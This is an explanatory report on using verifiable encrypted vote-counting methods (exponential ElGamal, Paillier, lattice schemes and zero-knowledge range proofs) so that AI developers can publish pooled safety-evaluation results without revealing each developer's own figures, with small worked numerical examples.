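# Encrypted vote counting as a model for pooling AI evaluation and training results in private

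## Secret ballots, secret test results and the terms used to compare them

In encrypted vote counting, election officials add up the ballots in encrypted form and decrypt only the total. Anyone can check the count afterwards, and nobody has to see an individual vote. Cryptographers have developed the method since the 1980s, and a Belgian university has used it to elect its president. It might also suit a much smaller and less trusting group, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). These companies ("developers" below) hold the results of safety tests. Outsiders would like to know how the industry as a whole is doing, but each developer would rather not have its own results published next to its rivals'.

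Keeler and Smyth (2026) argue in *Secrecy and Verifiability* that an electronic election needs two properties that seem to conflict. Ballot secrecy means that not even the organisers learn how anyone voted, and verifiability means that people can check that the outcome matches the ballots. Either is easy to achieve alone. Signed ballots are easy to check but not secret, while a sealed machine that takes in ballots and prints only a winner keeps the votes secret but gives people no way to check the result. Test results present the same choice. A league table of named developers can be checked, like signed ballots, but it reveals each developer's results. If an industry body instead announces an average without showing its working, those results stay private but outsiders can't check the average.

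### What developers test, and what they keep back

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, whether it behaves as intended, or how well its safeguards hold. Typically the evaluator gives the model a fixed set of prompts, scores the answers by a stated rule and reports a number. That number should come with a range of uncertainty. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right and whose true rate on similar questions could plausibly lie between 74% and 89%. The guide also calls for evaluators to report the model version, the settings and the scoring method, since a change in any of them can change the score.

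Developers publish some of this, but unevenly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts possible disclosure into levels, from bare assertions about internal test runs, through methods and sample sizes, to full reports with transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. Company promises tend to be vague about the level. Amazon's safety framework, for instance, commits the company to publishing "information about" its evaluations when it launches a frontier model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework at 25% for sharing results, because such information need not include all the results. Rivals sometimes test each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own evaluations on the other's models, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025)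 recounts, but those models were already available to the public.

AI developers and evaluators withhold information for several reasons. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists the concerns that make companies refuse access to outside researchers, which are system security, user privacy and intellectual property. Some secrecy is good practice. ISED advises evaluators not to publish question sets about weapons or cyberattacks, or working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. It also advises keeping part of every test set private, because published questions end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Developers also withhold bad scores to avoid embarrassment, since a developer that is alone in publishing one looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing.

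Most of the dangerous detail is in prompts and transcripts. A count of failures contains almost none of it, so developers withhold the count mainly because they worry about rivals and their reputation, and a joint total might relieve those worries. A yes/no answer on dangerous capabilities is slightly more sensitive, because thieves could also learn from a public "yes" whose model is worth stealing.

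The example used here has five developers, A to E, and invented figures. Each developer holds two numbers. The first is its answer to "Has any of your models crossed a stated danger threshold?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The second is its count of failures on 1,000 test prompts, which all five have run under the same conditions so that the counts can be meaningfully added.

| Developer | Threshold crossed? | Failures on 1,000 prompts |
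|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 95 |
| E | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 2 | 180 |

The bottom row gives useful totals. Two of the five developers have a model past the threshold, and the industry's failure rate on this test is 180 in 5,000, or 3.6%. But Developer D has good reason not to want its 95 failures compared with Developer C's 7. The task is to publish the bottom row in a form that outsiders can check, without revealing the rows above it.

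### An encrypted election from start to finish

An election of this kind begins with a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt. In a well-designed scheme, several trustees each hold only a share of the private key, and a set number of them, such as any two of three, must act together to decrypt. Cryptographers call this threshold decryption.

The voter encrypts a 1 or a 0 with the public key to produce her ballot. Her software mixes a fresh random number into the encryption, so two "yes" ballots look different and nobody can identify a vote by comparing ballots. The same procedure works for numbers that are not votes, so the more general terms are "contributor" for whoever submits an encrypted number and "entry" for the encrypted number.

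Encryption would also hide cheating, such as a voter encrypting 500 instead of 1. To prevent this, she attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that her entry is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. The entry and proof then go onto a bulletin board, a public record that only allows additions. The voter can check there that her entry arrived unaltered.

Once voting closes, anyone can combine the encrypted entries without a key, because additively homomorphic encryption allows encrypted numbers to be combined into an encryption of their sum. The trustees then use their shares to decrypt only that combined item. They publish the tally, which is the only number the process is meant to reveal, along with a proof that they decrypted it correctly. A sceptic can recheck the whole record by checking the proof on every entry, redoing the combination and checking the trustees' proof.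 Keeler and Smyth note that this check uses only public information.

The procedure is almost the same for the five developers. Developer A encrypts 0 and 12, B encrypts 1 and 40, and so on. The proof for the second number must show that it is between 0 and 1,000. The developers post ten entries on the board, and the trustees decrypt two sums.

The guarantee of a correct count is stronger than the guarantee of secrecy. The proofs protect the count even if every official is corrupt, but entries stay secret only as long as enough trustees follow the rules, because the key shares that decrypt the tally could also decrypt any single entry.

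### Where the method came from

The idea of an election that any interested party can check goes back to Chaum's 1981 paper *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*. Voters would send their ballots through an anonymous mail system and sign them with pseudonyms from an official roster. Four years later, Benaloh and Fischer's *A Robust and Verifiable Cryptographically Secure Election Scheme* proposed a system in which all communication is public, votes are encrypted, and a "government" releases the tally with a proof that everyone can verify. *A Cryptographic Scheme for Computerized General Elections* distinguishes the two approaches by what they hide, which is the voters' identities in Chaum's scheme and the content of their votes in Benaloh's.

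The government itself could read the ballots in the 1985 scheme, an obvious flaw that Benaloh, then publishing as Josh Cohen, soon fixed. *Improving Privacy in Cryptographic Elections* (Cohen 1994), a report that first circulated in 1986, divides the government into any number of "tellers" and keeps the votes private as long as one teller is honest. Benaloh's 1987 doctoral thesis developed the approach at length. In 1997 Ronald Cramer, Rosario Gennaro and Berry Schoenmakers greatly reduced the work for the voter, who now had to post only one encrypted ballot with its proof, however many authorities shared the key.

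*Helios* (Adida, 2008) presented the first web-based voting system of this kind, with software that ordinary people could use. The system shuffled the encrypted ballots, proved that it had shuffled them correctly and then decrypted them one by one. It did not yet add up votes in encrypted form. A single server held the key, so voters had to rely on it for privacy, as the paper acknowledges: "Trust no one for integrity, trust Helios for privacy." That was acceptable for student governments and clubs. AI developers might well put privacy ahead of integrity, since they can correct a wrong total later but can't take back a leaked failure count.

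A year later, Helios switched to adding votes, for a reason that is also relevant to the developers. The Université catholique de Louvain wanted to elect its president with votes weighted differently for different groups, without revealing the result within each group. Shuffling could not do this because it opens every ballot. Adida, de Marneffe and colleagues describe the rebuilt system in *Electing a University President using Open-Audit Voting*. It adds the encrypted votes and needs several trustees to decrypt the result. Almost 4,000 people voted in each round, and in the first round the leading candidate fell two votes short of winning outright.

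The choice between shuffling and adding matters even more with five contributors. Kiayias and Yung compare the main families of encrypted voting in *The Vector-Ballot E-Voting Approach* and credit the adding family with fast counting and public verifiability. That family cannot handle write-in candidates, because free text cannot be added, but developers pooling counts have no write-ins. A shuffle would publish the list 7, 12, 26, 40, 95 without names, and people in the industry would immediately start guessing who reported the 95.

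### Five questions to put to any scheme

Calling a system "private" or "verifiable" is imprecise. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides a more exact vocabulary. Structured transparency means that a system enforces standards fixed in advance about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. The paper's examples include the secret ballot and the bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

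Sharing information directly has two problems. Recipients can do as they like with their copy, and it often contains more than they need. For example, showing a driver's licence to prove one's age also reveals one's address. A trusted third party can deal with both problems by looking at everything and reporting only what matters, but then somebody has to watch the third party. Developers have accepted that arrangement at least once. In early 2026, four of them gave non-public information to a single outside assessor for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An encrypted tally is an attempt to avoid the need for such a third party.

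Trask and colleagues break the problem into five parts, and illustrate each with a letter.

Input privacy means that others can process your information without seeing it. The envelope does this for a letter, and encryption does it for the entries on the bulletin board.

Output privacy means that nobody can work back from the published result to what any participant put in. Encryption does not provide this, because the tally is public by design, so sensitive information has to be left out of the result itself. In an election with thousands of voters, the total reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but with five developers it reveals more. If the first column had added up to 5, everyone would know every developer's answer.

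Input verification means checking that the data entered is genuine. In an election, a proof that the encrypted entry is a 0 or a 1 is enough, because whatever the voter chooses is her vote. A similar proof is not enough for test results, because a failure count can be false. If D had 95 failures, it could encrypt 5 instead, and its proof would still correctly show that the entry lies between 0 and 1,000.

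Output verification, represented by the wax seal in the letter analogy, means checking that the result follows from the inputs. Encrypted elections do this very well, and the method works equally well for developers pooling their results, because a recount works the same way for five entries as for five thousand.

Flow governance covers who controls the whole arrangement and who may change it. For the letter, a safe with a combination lock provides it. In an election, it covers who the trustees are and what they may open. The five developers would also have to decide who picks the test, how often to count, and what happens if one of them drops out.

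Not every use needs all five parts. Trask and colleagues think both kinds of verification are probably unnecessary for pooled readings from household electricity meters, since nobody gains by falsifying the data. AI companies, however, could gain by falsifying reports on their own safety. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the five parts to AI, where verification can prove which version of a model was tested and that its owner ran the evaluator's code without altering it.

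### Earlier ideas for using such cryptography on AI

In 2016, after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the writer Gwern Branwen sketched a way for two rival countries to find out whose AI was ahead. Branwen worried that in an arms race each side might over- or underestimate the other and act rashly. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI software leaves no radioactive trace for them to detect. Branwen modeled the scheme on a classic puzzle in which two millionaires learn which of them is richer without disclosing their fortunes. Each country would give the other its best AI in encrypted form. Both would run the two systems, still encrypted, on test problems generated from random numbers that both sides had contributed to, so that neither could prepare for them. The output would show only which AI had scored better, not by how much.

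Readers immediately raised objections. One was that computing on encrypted data is so slow that the AI might be obsolete before its test finished. The reply was that a tenfold or hundredfold overhead would be acceptable for national security, but this did not settle whether the real overhead would be that low. Another objection was that a bare ranking might push the country behind to race harder and tempt the one in front to strike while it led, whereas arms inspections verify a ceiling, such as a maximum number of warheads. Someone also doubted that a benchmark suited to this kind of test would measure what makes an AI useful in war.

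The first objection doesn't apply to a tally, because a tally encrypts only a few small numbers and the models stay where they are. But its inputs are harder to verify than those in Branwen's scheme, where each country runs the test itself and can be deceived only about whether the other side submitted its best system. Branwen argued that a country has a reason to submit its best, because it learns nothing from hearing that a weak AI is "worse".

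That argument fails for a sum. Suppose D enters 5 instead of 95, and the tally comes out at 90. D subtracts its 5 and learns that the other four had 85 failures between them, the same as if it had entered the true number. Only the others get a wrong number. A joint count therefore needs either an outside reason for contributors to be honest or a way of tying each entry to a real test.

Later suggestions come closer to pooling. Bluemke and colleagues propose that members of a consortium could share information about model safety and accidents anonymously while proving that each report came from, for example, a verified employee of a given institution. They had in mind the doctored screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that circulated on Twitter. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) raises the possibility that several companies could examine their combined training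 data for bias or safety problems through secure multiparty computation, methods that let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The trials held so far have instead involved one evaluator and one developer, each keeping something secret from the other. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports one such trial on a proprietary Google model.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proposal for AI developers to add up their evaluation results under encryption, and no sign that any group of them has tried it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still listed even the looser goal of sharing incident reports without exposing company secrets as future work.

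## Adding numbers while they stay encrypted

Most elections that add up encrypted votes use exponential ElGamal, a variant of a scheme that Taher Elgamal published in 1985. The rebuilt Helios uses it, as does ElectionGuard, a free toolkit that Microsoft began in 2018. Public elections in five US states have since used ElectionGuard (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024, *ElectionGuard*). Exponential ElGamal needs only multiplication and remainders, so a reader can work through a small example by hand.

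### Powers and remainders

The miniature version works modulo 23, which means replacing every result by its remainder after division by 23. So 2 × 16 = 32 becomes 9. Multiplying by 2 over and over gives these values:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2, modulo 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

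The next power, 2^11, is 1 again, and the list repeats. These eleven values form a group, because multiplying any two of them gives a value on the list. The number 2 is the group's generator, written g, because its powers produce the whole list. Its order is 11, the length of the list.

Encrypted counting depends on the fact that multiplying two values adds their exponents. For example, the table shows 4 under the exponent 2 and 8 under the exponent 3. Their product is 32, which becomes 9, and the table shows 9 under the exponent 5.

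A computer can quickly find the value for any exponent, however large. Finding the exponent from the value is called the discrete logarithm problem. In the miniature group, a reader can look up the exponent in the table. ElectionGuard's prime has 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits, and the table for its group would need about 10^77 columns. No known method for ordinary computers can find a random exponent in a group like that in a practical amount of time.

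The private key is a secret exponent s, which several trustees can hold in shares. The public key is h = g^s. With s = 3, h is 2^3 = 8. To encrypt a number m, a contributor picks a fresh random number r and posts a pair of values as its entry:

(g^r, g^m · h^r)

The second value is the number, encoded as g^m, multiplied by a mask, h^r. The first value, g^r, lets the holder of s remove the mask, because (g^r)^s = g^(rs) = h^r. Everyone else can see g^r and h but has no practical way to compute h^r from them. The scheme also relies on the stronger decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that outsiders cannot even tell the mask from a random member of the group.

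To add two entries, anyone can multiply their first values together and their second values together:

(g^r₁ · g^r₂, g^m₁h^r₁ · g^m₂h^r₂) = (g^(r₁+r₂), g^(m₁+m₂) · h^(r₁+r₂))

Multiplying two entries gives an entry for m₁ + m₂, with r₁ + r₂ as its random number. Elgamal's original scheme encrypted m itself rather than g^m, so multiplying two entries gave an encryption of m₁m₂. Putting m in the exponent turns that product into a sum.

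### Five answers, worked through

Suppose the five developers hold a second round some months later, with a question about a new danger threshold. A and C answer yes and the others answer no. All five encrypt their answers with g = 2 and h = 8.

| Developer | Answer m | Random number r | Entry (g^r, g^m · h^r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | (4, 13) |
| B | 0 | 4 | (16, 2) |
| C | 1 | 3 | (8, 12) |
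| D | 0 | 1 | (2, 8) |
| E | 0 | 6 | (18, 13) |

The first value in A's entry is 2^2 = 4. The mask is 8^2 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. Multiplying 18 by 2^1 gives 36, which leaves 13 as the second value. B, D and E all encrypted 0, yet their entries have nothing visible in common. A and E have the same second value although they gave opposite answers.

Anyone can now combine the entries by multiplying them. The product of the first values, 4 × 16 × 8 × 2 × 18, leaves a remainder of 9. The product of the second values, 13 × 2 × 12 × 8 × 13, leaves a remainder of 18. The encrypted tally is therefore (9, 18).

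To remove the combined mask, the trustees raise 9 to the secret power 3, which gives 729, or 16 modulo 23. Then they divide 18 by 16 modulo 23, which means finding the number that gives 18 when multiplied by 16. That number is 4, because 4 × 16 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. Since 4 = 2^2, the tally is 2.

That last step is a search for an exponent, a problem that is supposed to be too hard to solve. The trustees can solve it here because five yes/no answers can only add up to a number from 0 to 5, so they try six exponents at most, whereas an attacker looking for s has to search the whole group.

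Real keys are vastly larger than those in the miniature group, where anyone can see from the table that 8 is the third power of 2 and so work out the private key. Contributors who are also rivals might suspect each other of planting a weakness in the large numbers. ElectionGuard leaves little room for this because a fixed recipe determines its prime, with the middle digits taken from the natural logarithm of 2.

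Encrypted counting with keys of that size has also matched a hand count of paper ballots. In February 2020, 398 people in Fulton, Wisconsin, voted with ElectionGuard, and officials then counted the paper ballots by hand. The two totals first differed by one vote, but they matched after a recount found a paper ballot in the wrong pile.

### Counts instead of yes and no

The formula also works when m is larger than 1. In the second round the developers also rerun the 1,000 test prompts. A and C again have 12 and 7 failures, while B, D and E have reduced theirs to 30, 45 and 16. The total is 110 failures in 5,000, or 2.2%. Developer A encrypts its count as (g^r, g^12 · h^r), the others encrypt theirs the same way, and the product of the five entries encrypts g^110.

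The miniature group is too small for a total of 110. Its powers repeat every eleven steps, and 110 is ten times eleven, so the trustees would decrypt a 1 and announce zero failures. The group's order has to be larger than any possible total. ElectionGuard's order is just under 2^256, so in practice the search limits how large a total can be.

*A homomorphic encryption-based secure electronic voting scheme* (Huszti, 2011) mentions three ways to search: trial and error, the baby-step giant-step method and Pollard's rho method. Trial and error is good enough for a total of at most 5,000, but baby-step giant-step is much quicker. The trustees first store the powers g^0 to g^70 in a table, then repeatedly divide the decrypted value by g^71 until the result appears in the table. If the total is 110, one division gives g^39, and the trustees add 71 and 39 to get 110. Any total up to 5,000 takes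 at most 70 divisions.

The work grows with the square root of the largest possible total. A total of up to a trillion needs a table of about a million values and a million divisions, which an ordinary computer can manage. A total near 10^26, roughly the number of operations in a large training run, would need a table of ten trillion values, or about 5,000 terabytes at 512 bytes each. Contributors with numbers this large have to use bigger units or a different scheme.

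### Decimals, negative numbers and weights

Exponents are whole numbers, so contributors must convert decimals first. If a test gives an average harm score of 3.47, the developer encrypts 347 hundredths. All five developers must agree on the unit beforehand, because an encrypted entry doesn't show whether its developer used tenths or hundredths. Rounding changes each entry by at most half a unit, so the total of five is off by at most two and a half units and the average by at most half a unit. Smaller units reduce this error but make the total larger, which lengthens the search for it. The number of steps grows only with the square root of the largest possible total, so rates recorded in millionths, which add up to at most five million, would take a little over 2,000 steps.

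Negative numbers also work, for instance to report a change since the last round. In the 1997 voting scheme of Cramer, Gennaro and Schoenmakers, as Huszti describes it, a yes counts as +1 and a no as −1, so the trustees decrypt the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. In the developers' second round the result would be 2 − 3 = −1, and the search would have to cover negative exponents too.

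Anyone can also multiply a hidden number by a known one, by raising both values of the entry to the power of the known number. If A's answer should count three times, its entry (4, 13) becomes (4^3, 13^3), or (18, 12), which decrypts to 3. Louvain needed such weights for its presidential election, and ElectionGuard's release notes list support for them as new in version 2.1. The weights are public, so weighting by each developer's number of users, for example, would require the developers to disclose those numbers.

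This method can't divide encrypted numbers, but the trustees can decrypt the total, and anyone can then divide it by five to get the average. If the developers ran different numbers of prompts, each can encrypt its number of failures and its number of prompts. Dividing total failures by total prompts then gives the pooled failure rate. Averaging the five separate rates would give a developer that ran 50 prompts as much influence as one that ran 5,000.

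### Lists of entries

A single total for all kinds of failure may hide the most important information. Forty failures on malware requests and none on pathogen requests call for a different response from the reverse. The developers can therefore submit a list of encrypted counts, one for each hazard category. As Benaloh and colleagues explain, ElectionGuard's ballots already contain a separate encrypted value for each option, and the software multiplies together the values in the same position across all ballots.

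Suppose the categories are cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, and D's 45 failures split into 20, 5 and 20. Each developer, including D, posts three encrypted entries. A developer with no failures in a category posts an encrypted 0, because a blank entry would reveal that it had none. The trustees decrypt the three totals. Each additional category gives outsiders more detail, but also another number they can use to guess individual developers' results.

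Lists can also show how results are spread out. If the slots stand for ranges, such as 0 to 10 failures, 11 to 30, and more than 30, each developer puts a 1 in the slot that fits its count and 0 in the others. The second round would then give totals of 1, 3 and 1. A sum alone can't show whether one developer had most of the failures or what the largest count was.

### Paillier and Damgård-Jurik

Pascal Paillier published a scheme in 1999 that does away with the search. Its public key is a number n, the product of two large secret primes, and the contributor computes the entry modulo n²:

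(1 + n)^m · r^n

Multiplying out the first factor, (1 + n)^m, gives 1 + mn plus multiples of n². Those multiples are zero modulo n², so only 1 + mn remains. Subtracting 1 and dividing by n then gives m.

With n = 15, the product of 3 and 5, the arithmetic is modulo 225. To encrypt the number 2, a contributor first computes 16^2 = 256, which leaves a remainder of 31, or 1 + 2 × 15. With r = 2, the mask is 2^15, which leaves 143. The contributor multiplies 31 by 143, which leaves 158, the encrypted entry. Anyone who knows the two primes can calculate a power that turns every mask into 1. For 3 and 5, that power is 4, the least common multiple of 3 − 1 and 5 − 1. Raising 158 to the fourth power leaves 121, or 1 + 8 × 15. Dividing the 8 by 4 recovers the 2.

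Multiplying Paillier entries adds the hidden numbers, as with ElGamal, but the total can be anything up to n, which has around 900 digits for a 3,072-bit key. The trustees could read a total of 10^26 as easily as a total of 2. One entry can also hold a whole list of counts. If a developer has 12 failures in one category and 3 in the next, it can encrypt 120003, reserving four digits for each category. With five developers, no category can exceed 5,000, so each total fits in its four digits.

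Ivan Damgård and Mads Jurik extended the scheme to even larger numbers by working modulo n^(k+1), which makes room for numbers up to n^k, as Jurik (2003) shows in *Extensions to the Paillier Cryptosystem with Applications to Cryptological Protocols*. An entry is then (k + 1)/k times as long as the number it can hold. Paillier's scheme is the case k = 1, where the entry is twice as long, and at k = 4 it is a quarter longer. Decryption recovers the number in stages, first modulo n, then modulo n², and so on, again without a search. The extra room helps in elections with many candidates, but Paillier's scheme would already have more than enough room for five developers with a few dozen categories.

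Both schemes rest on the decisional composite residuosity assumption that nobody without the two prime factors of n can tell an n-th power modulo n² from a random number. Jurik proves that the larger versions are secure exactly when Paillier's is, so the extra room doesn't weaken the encryption. Anyone who can factor n can decrypt everything, so companies that distrust each other first need someone to produce n without keeping the primes. ElGamal avoids this problem because each trustee can pick their own secret and the trustees can combine the matching public keys.

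### Lattice schemes

Lattice schemes instead hide numbers by adding small errors to equations. A toy version works modulo 1,000 with the secret key 37. Encrypting a 1 starts with a random number, say 205. Multiplying it by 37 gives 7,585, which is 585 modulo 1,000. Adding 100 to represent the 1, plus a small error of 2, gives 687, so the encrypted entry is (205, 687). A second 1, with the random number 411 and an error of −1, becomes (411, 306).

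Adding the two entries gives (616, 993). Decryption multiplies 616 by 37, keeps the last three digits of the product, 792, and subtracts them from 993, which gives 201. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes the error and gives 200, which represents a total of 2. The errors add up as entries are added, and the answer would be wrong if their sum reached 50, but practical schemes have ample room for five small errors.

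In this toy example, the contributor needs the secret key to encrypt. Practical schemes avoid this by publishing a public key built from equations of the same kind. They also replace the single key number with hundreds or thousands of numbers. An attacker could find these numbers with school algebra if the equations had no errors, but the errors turn the task into the "learning with errors" problem, for which no efficient method is known.

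Lattice schemes can multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them, which makes comparisons possible, and some work directly with approximate decimals. Their entries are much bigger: a common setting uses two lists of 4,096 numbers with 109 bits each, about 110 kilobytes in all, though one entry can hold thousands of slots.

| Scheme | What it can add | Size of one entry | Speed | Assumption | Would a quantum computer break it? |
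|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential ElGamal, 4,096-bit prime | Whole numbers with a total small enough to search for | 1,024 bytes | Quick to encrypt, with a search at the end | Decisional Diffie-Hellman | Yes |
| Paillier, 3,072-bit n | Whole numbers with a total below n | 768 bytes | Slower to encrypt, no search | Decisional composite residuosity | Yes |
| Damgård-Jurik, same n, k = 2 | Whole numbers with a total below n² | 1,152 bytes | Slower still, no search | Same as Paillier | Yes |
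| Lattice, common setting | Long lists of numbers, also products | About 110 kilobytes | Quick arithmetic on bulky data, no search | Learning with errors | No efficient attack known |

Paillier is slower because its exponents are longer. Encrypting with a 3,072-bit key means raising r to a power about 3,072 bits long, while ElectionGuard's exponents have 256 bits. Jurik describes a shortcut that makes encryption four times as fast as a straightforward version of Paillier's scheme. ElGamal can also run on elliptic curves, a different kind of group in which an entry takes less than 100 bytes. Benaloh and colleagues chose ordinary remainders anyway, because they wanted election checking to be a reasonable project for a first programming class. That priority makes sense for the developers too, since a joint figure is only worth publishing if outsiders will check it.

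### Quantum computers and the warnings of December 2026

A large quantum computer could use Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm to factor n and find discrete logarithms, and so decrypt every ElGamal, Paillier and Damgård-Jurik entry on a bulletin board, including those from old rounds. No such machine exists yet, but the danger began to look less remote for another reason in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation, which cites recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some of the cryptography now in use.

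Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, were unaffected. The companies have restricted access to the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

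Paillier, like RSA, relies on the difficulty of factoring, and ElGamal, like elliptic-curve systems, relies on the difficulty of discrete logarithms. It is not publicly known whether the new weaknesses extend to encrypted tallies, but it would be imprudent to start a new tally assuming they don't. If they do, they would threaten secrecy more than the count. Benaloh and colleagues say that checking an ElectionGuard result relies only on a weak assumption about a hash function, a standard tool for fingerprinting data, so breaking ElGamal would expose the entries without letting anyone fake the total.

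Lattice schemes look safer, but the developers would need to check their chosen settings separately. In the same week, Jungco (2026) reported in *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* that Anthropic's Claude had found a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, although NIST's current standards hold up. Anthropic and OpenAI describe that work as unrelated to the weaknesses they found. The standards' security doesn't automatically extend to lattice schemes for adding numbers, which use different settings. These often have smaller errors relative to the modulus, which makes the underlying problem easier to solve.

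### What it costs

ElectionGuard provides measurements of computing and storage requirements at a much larger scale. For an audit system meant to handle up to a million ballots, the election-software maker VotingWorks needed about 1,000 processor cores to encrypt fast enough. Each encrypted ballot took up about a megabyte, so a million would have filled about a terabyte. According to ElectionGuard, version 2.0 cut the size of the proofs by more than 90% and the whole election record by a factor of about three.

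Encryption has also become faster. It mostly involves raising the same two numbers, g and the public key, to different powers, so software can calculate many of these powers in advance and store them in tables. On a 2013 Mac Pro, Benaloh and colleagues found that these tables made encryption 5.1 to 8.6 times as fast, depending on their size. Checking became only about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, because it mostly involves other numbers. Writing the vote as a power of the public key instead of g saved another 13%.

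Five developers with one answer and one count each would post ten entries, or about 10 kilobytes before proofs. If each reported on 20 hazard categories instead, the hundred entries would take up about 100 kilobytes, less than a typical photo. Lattice entries would total about half a megabyte, with each developer's whole list packed into one entry. An ordinary laptop could encrypt, add and check all of this, and running the 1,000 test prompts through a frontier model would take far more computing than encrypting the result. ElGamal's efficiency, which makes it attractive for a national election, therefore matters little here, and the developers can choose a scheme based on how long it will keep their numbers secret and how easily outsiders can check it.

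## Proving that an encrypted entry is valid and that the count is right

Encrypted addition works for any number, including those nobody should be able to enter. In the developers' second round, A and C answered yes, so the true tally was 2. E answered no and encrypted a 0 as (18, 13). E could have cancelled both yes answers by encrypting −2 instead. In the miniature group, 2^−2 is 6, because 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. With the same random number, E's entry would be (18, 9), and the five entries would multiply to (9, 16) instead of (9, 18). The trustees would divide 16 by the mask, also 16, to get 1, which is 2^0, and would wrongly announce that no developer had crossed the threshold.

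Nobody could spot this on the bulletin board, because (18, 9) looks as random as any other entry. The trustees could find the −2 by decrypting E's entry, but the scheme is meant to avoid decrypting individual entries. E therefore has to attach a proof that its entry encrypts either 0 or 1, without revealing which.

### The either/or proof

David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published the main ingredient in 1992. An entry that hides a 0 has the form (g^r, h^r), so its two values are the same secret power of g and of h. The Chaum-Pedersen proof shows that two values are related in this way and keeps the power secret. For E's honest entry (18, 13), where r = 6, it runs like this:

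1. E picks a new random number, say 5, and sends the checker g^5 and h^5, which are 9 and 16. This pair is the commitment.
2. The checker sends back a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. E multiplies the challenge by r and adds its random number, which gives 3 × 6 + 5 = 23. Exponents in this group repeat every eleven steps, so E sends 1 as its response.
4. The checker tests whether g^1 equals 9 × 18^3 and whether h^1 equals 16 × 13^3. Modulo 23 these come to 2 and 8, so both tests succeed.

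E must fix the commitment before it sees the challenge. If its entry did not hide a 0, at most one of the eleven possible challenges would have a response that passes both tests. In ElectionGuard's group, the chance of cheating successfully is about one in 10^77. The response reveals nothing about r, because the random number added in step 3 makes every possible response equally likely.

On its own, this proof would reveal E's answer, since it shows that the entry is an encrypted 0. In 1994 Ronald Cramer, Ivan Damgård and Berry Schoenmakers published an either/or version that avoids this problem. It relies on the fact that anyone who knows the challenge in advance can fake a Chaum-Pedersen proof by choosing the response first and then calculating a commitment to match.

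E gives a real proof for 0 and a fake one for 1. If the entry hid a 1, dividing its second value by g would leave a pair of the form (g^r, h^r). E's entry leaves (18, 18), which does not have that form, so E chooses a challenge of 4 and a response of 9 first, then computes the commitment that fits them, (13, 8). E sends the commitments for both proofs, and the checker replies with a single challenge, say 7, which E must split between them. The fake proof already uses 4, so E uses 3 for the real one and answers it as before. The checker confirms that 3 + 4 = 7 and tests both proofs, which look equally genuine. If E had entered −2, it would have had to fake both proofs and fix both challenges in advance, and these would have added up to 7 only by luck.

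This proof needs the checker to send a challenge live, but a voter can't stay online to answer everyone who may want to check the election later. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how to remove this step. The contributor computes the challenge by hashing the entry and the commitments, then posts the finished proof. A good hash function is unpredictable, so E can find a commitment that leads to a convenient challenge only by trial and error. That would take about eleven attempts in the miniature group, but it is infeasible with 10^77 possible challenges.

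### Counts between 0 and 1,000

A failure count needs a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. Adding more alternatives to the either/or proof produces one. Helios does this to limit how many candidates a voter selects. Adida and colleagues describe a proof for each option that it hides 0 or 1, and a longer proof that the options add up to an allowed number. Louvain required at least one selection and included "blank vote" as an option, so that nobody could cast a blank vote by accident.

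The developers also need both proofs if they each report a range for the number of failures instead of an exact count. Without the second proof, a developer could put a 1 in every range.

For a count up to 1,000, a single either/or proof would have 1,001 alternatives and take about 64 kilobytes, at 64 bytes for each challenge and response pair. Building the count from encrypted digits takes less space. Each developer posts ten encrypted digits worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 489, each with a proof that it is 0 or 1. For Developer A's 12 failures, the digits worth 4 and 8 are 1 and the rest are 0. The first nine digits can make any number up to 511, and adding 489 extends this to exactly 1,000, so no choice of digits can fall outside the range.

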